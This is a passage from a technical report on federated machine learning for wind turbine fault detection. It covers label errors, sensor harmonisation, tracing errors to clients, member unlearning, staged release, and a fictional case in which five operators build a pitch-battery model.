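Wrong labels are common enough to matter. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used a language model to relabel 16,316 maintenance records from 280 turbines at 31 onshore wind farms, all originally labelled "corrective" or "predictive". The model changed the maintenance type of 24.5% of the records, mostly from corrective to preventive, inspection, reset or predictive. It also moved 1,095 records of pitch repairs, which had been filed under rotor blades or central hydraulics, to a separate pitch category.

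A fault classifier trained on the old labels could treat routine servicing as a fault, and it would have no separate class for pitch faults. If only one member of a federation had such labels, its update would still look ordinary to the coordinator.

The new labels contain errors too. One of the researchers checked 800 records and approved 94.8% of the system codes and 87.3% of the maintenance types, but only 77.5% of the failure-mode results. Pooling would not have fixed the old labels, since these records were already in one archive. Fixing them required rereading the technicians' notes, which each member of a federation could do itself. Malyi and colleagues, however, sent their notes, with sensitive names masked, to a model run by OpenAI. An operator that wanted to keep its notes on site would need a language model that runs there.

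A joint model can also help clients find their own labeling mistakes. In *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, Scott, Luo and Ho (2026) gave some of ten clients images with random wrong labels and tested two ways to detect them. The loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the recorded label, was higher for a wrong label than for a right one 85% of the time on one dataset and 95% on the other. The model's uncertainty about the image did no better than chance, because a model can confidently classify a picture as a dog even if the label says "cat".

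Clients calculated these scores locally and sent the server only summary figures. Scott and colleagues warn against using such figures to rank clients, because unusual data can look like bad data. A farm with a rare bearing design might be ranked as the worst labeller.

Random mistakes are also easier to handle than consistent ones. If a farm always files pitch faults under hydraulics, the model may learn that mistake. *A Second Opinion for Every Label* (2026) presents a method for consistent mistakes, also for images. Each client splits its data in half, and the clients jointly train two models, each on one half from every client. Each model then checks the labels in the halves it wasn't trained on. A single client's mistake has less influence on these models because they also learn from clients that label the fault differently. If only one operator has ever had the fault, the other clients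 have no examples to offset its mistake.

Experts can compare labels before training starts. *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021) proposes that several experts label the same cases and state how confident they are. Operators could do this with a few dozen anonymised cases, if they were willing to share that many.

### Sensors that don't match

Before clients can train together, they have to agree on what each input means. The three farms in the dataset by Gück and colleagues have 54, 63 and 238 sensors, and at the two German farms the operator replaced every missing value with zero. If a bearing runs at 60 °C and 5% of its readings are false zeros, a model that learns the average will predict 57 °C.

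*Industrial Tokenization for LLM-Based Health Intelligence* (2026) points out that SCADA platforms also differ in how they define variables and control the machine. Even turbines from the same manufacturer can record different signals if they belong to different generations.

Hospitals have a similar problem. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) describes software in which each site converts its own records to a shared schema, a fixed list of variables with agreed meanings and formats. In a test with two very different hospital datasets, all sites converted their records by changing settings. A wind federation could similarly agree on variable names, units, averaging periods and a code for missing values.

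A schema can't show whether two sensors called "bearing temperature" are in the same place. Simple physical checks would catch some differences. For instance, after a turbine has stood still for a day, its bearing should be about as warm as the air around it. Clients can run these checks locally and report which ones failed.

### Tracing an error to its source

If the joint model keeps classifying healthy batteries as weak, the cause could be a faulty sensor, a labelling mistake or deliberate poisoning at any client. *FedDebug* (2023) notes that the model's parameters alone give no meaningful clue.

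In *TraceFL*, Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023) trace single predictions back to clients. Their program finds the neurons in the joint model that mattered most for a prediction and calculates how much each client's parameters contributed to them. In tests on images and text, they changed one label throughout the data of one client in ten. The program identified that client about 99% of the time, taking less than four seconds on average.

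This wouldn't work with secure aggregation, because the program needs each client's own model. It also looks for the client that trained on the predicted label. If only one operator has ever had a failed pitch battery, the program would trace almost every battery alarm to that operator, whether the alarm was right or wrong. The coordinator can use the result to decide whom to ask, but someone still has to check the records.

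*FedGT* (2023) offers a compromise: it puts operators in overlapping groups and shows the coordinator only each group's combined model. With five operators, one group could be A, B and C and the other C, D and E. If only one operator has bad data and both group models do badly on a test, that operator must be C. If only the first model does badly, it must be A or B. More groups would narrow this down but reveal more. For example, a coordinator that knew the sum of the updates from A, B and C and the sum from A and B could subtract one from the other to get C's update.

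*VeilFL* (2026) keeps each client anonymous until it has sent a set number of invalid updates, after which a separate committee can identify it. This could deter repeated cheating, but it wouldn't find honest labelling mistakes, because nobody opens updates that pass the automatic check.

### When a member leaves

An operator may leave the federation, sell a wind farm or discover that a year of its data was wrong. Deleting its latest update doesn't fully remove the influence of its data, because its earlier updates shaped the models that the other operators continued to train.

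*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining from scratch without the member as the strongest guarantee that its influence is gone, but impractical for large models. Researchers have therefore developed shortcuts, including one covered in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) that rolls back a member's past updates and estimates a correction. *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, 2026) reports a method that removes a member's influence two to three times faster than retraining and lets participants check the result.

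Small fault models hardly need these shortcuts. The first Bern bearing model took just over ten minutes to train jointly, so a shortcut would save a few minutes and give a weaker guarantee. Without a shortcut, though, the remaining operators have to keep their old training data and take part in training again.

The departing member also needs some assurance that the others retrained. *EFU* (2025) points out that existing methods rely on the server to carry out a removal request. The member could run a membership test on the new model, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could fake test results. They suggest logging digital fingerprints of the updates and important files so an auditor can check the records later. No log can prove that a competitor has deleted its copy of the old model, so the contract has to cover deletion.

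Removing a departing operator's contribution can make the shared model less safe. If that operator had the only examples of a certain fault, the retrained model may no longer recognise it. The remaining members should repeat their acceptance tests before switching to the retrained model, and they need enough notice to do so.

### From acceptance test to release

Tests on recorded data can't reveal every problem, so each new joint model should reach the turbines gradually. The following measures would suit a federation:

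1. *Local acceptance test.* Each operator keeps some confirmed faults out of training and tests every new model on them. Nobody may use these faults to choose the network or the alarm threshold. Even a perfect score on ten faults would be weak evidence.
2. *Trial running.* The new model runs beside the old system for several months. Staff normally act on the old system's alarms and log both, but someone checks any serious warning from the new model.
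3. *Staged release.* Each operator first relies on the model at a few turbines, including some unusual ones. The trial or the first stage should include a winter.
4. *Rollback.* Operators keep the previous model with its thresholds and data preparation, because an old model can fail on inputs scaled for a new one. After a rollback, they recheck any turbine that the bad model had declared healthy.
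5. *Two signatures.* The coordinator signs the model, and each operator adds its own signature after the local test. The site's server runs only models with both, so an intruder at the coordinator can't install one alone.
6. *Independence from the protection system.* The model can't change trip limits or block a shutdown. Where possible, the two also use different sensors, since one broken thermometer could otherwise mislead both.

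Paterson and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's performance after release, with a fallback if it no longer meets its requirements, and looking for dangers that the original analysis missed. They mention a prostate cancer tool that could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue. Similarly, a turbine model could detect a weak battery but attribute it to the wrong blade.

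### Five operators and one battery model

Five fictional operators, A to E, have 400 turbines with electric pitch drives. They want a joint model that warns staff when a backup battery is weakening. Each turbine already tests its batteries under load every week and won't restart if one fails. The operators claim only that joint training is safer than training alone, so they don't have to show that a central store would be dangerous. They agree on these thresholds before testing:

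| Test | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld faults detected | At least 80% overall, and no operator below its local model | 86%, against 65% for local models |
| Warning time | At least 14 days for three-quarters of detected faults | 14 days or more for 79% |
| Membership test by an outside team | Right at most 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50% | 53% |
| Break-in attempt from the training server | No access to the control network | No access |
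| Rollback drill | Old model running everywhere within 24 hours | 5 hours |
| False alarms | At most 20 a year per 100 turbines at each operator | Failed at four operators |

The results for each operator show something odd:

| Operator | Turbines | Withheld faults | Found by local model | Found by joint model | False alarms per 100 turbines a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 30 | 21 | 26 | 34 |
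| B | 90 | 25 | 17 | 21 | 31 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 15 | 19 | 8 |
| D | 60 | 15 | 8 | 12 | 37 |
| E | 30 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 33 |

Operator C appears to have the best results by far. To find the cause of the false alarms, the operators retrain the model five times, leaving out a different member each time. Every run starts from a different random model so that the coordinator can't work out the missing member's update by comparing the first-round sums. Leaving out A, B, D or E changes little, but without C, false alarms at the other four fall from 34 to 14 per 100 turbines.

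An auditor visits C and reads 60 of its fault records. In 24 of them, the notes describe a working battery being replaced on schedule, but someone had filed the job as "corrective". The joint model had learned to flag old batteries as faulty. This caused false alarms at the other operators but raised the score at C, because C's withheld faults came from the same records and an alarm on a healthy old battery counted as correct.

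The premise that a model can be assured without inspecting all its data is the one that fails. Operator C's data report listed no missing values and plenty of confirmed faults, and C's acceptance test went well. The other operators' tests showed that something was wrong, but someone had to read C's notes to find out what.

The other four operators continue without C. Their new model finds 65 of their 80 withheld faults, or 81%, compared with 50 for the local models. None of the four does worse than before. The model only just meets the threshold, and with 80 faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 88%, so it might fail on another sample. Operator E has only ten withheld faults, too few to say much about how well the model works on its turbines.

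In a six-month trial, the 300 turbines produce 21 false alarms. If the true rate were at the limit of 20 a year per 100 turbines, the chance of 21 or fewer would be about 5%, so the operators accept the result and begin a staged release. C keeps its old system while it corrects its records. The safety case now requires an auditor to sample every member's fault labels before that member's data is used for training.

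### If the model may stop turbines

The operators might later want the model to stop a turbine when it detects a weak battery. The same model would then need a different safety case.

| | Advisory model | Model that may stop turbines |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A technician makes a needless trip | The turbine also loses output |
| Same error at every site | Staff get hundreds of alarms and grow suspicious | Hundreds of turbines may stop at once |
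| Missed fault | Other checks remain | Other checks remain, but people may rely on them less |
| Connection to the control network | Readings only need to go out | A stop command has to go in |
| Poisoned model | It misleads staff | It can also shut down turbines |

Stopping is usually the safe choice for a single turbine with weak batteries, because grid power is still available to turn its blades out of the wind. At 14 false alarms per 100 turbines a year, the 300 turbines would have 42 needless stops annually. If each lasted two days, they would take up less than 0.1% of the turbines' combined operating time.

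An error shared across the fleet would be much worse. Cold lowers battery voltage, so a model trained on too little winter data could misclassify the drop as a fault and stop most of the turbines on a freezing evening. The operators would need to test the model in severe cold and limit automatic stops, for example to ten turbines an hour until an engineer has checked the model.

The requirements for single decisions also become stricter. The car in the AMLAS example is allowed to wrongly detect a stop sign in up to 1% of frames, because later parts of the system combine many frames. A turbine model with the same error rate, making a decision every ten minutes, would signal a needless stop about 526 times per turbine each year. Limiting this to one needless stop per turbine in ten years would require at most one error in 525,600 decisions, or a rule that stops the turbine only after several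 suspicious readings in a row.

The stop command also breaks the one-way arrangement that keeps intruders on the training server away from the turbines. The operators could limit the damage by sending the command through a separate device that accepts only "stop" and enforces the hourly limit. The model should never be able to restart a turbine, cancel a trip or raise a trip limit.
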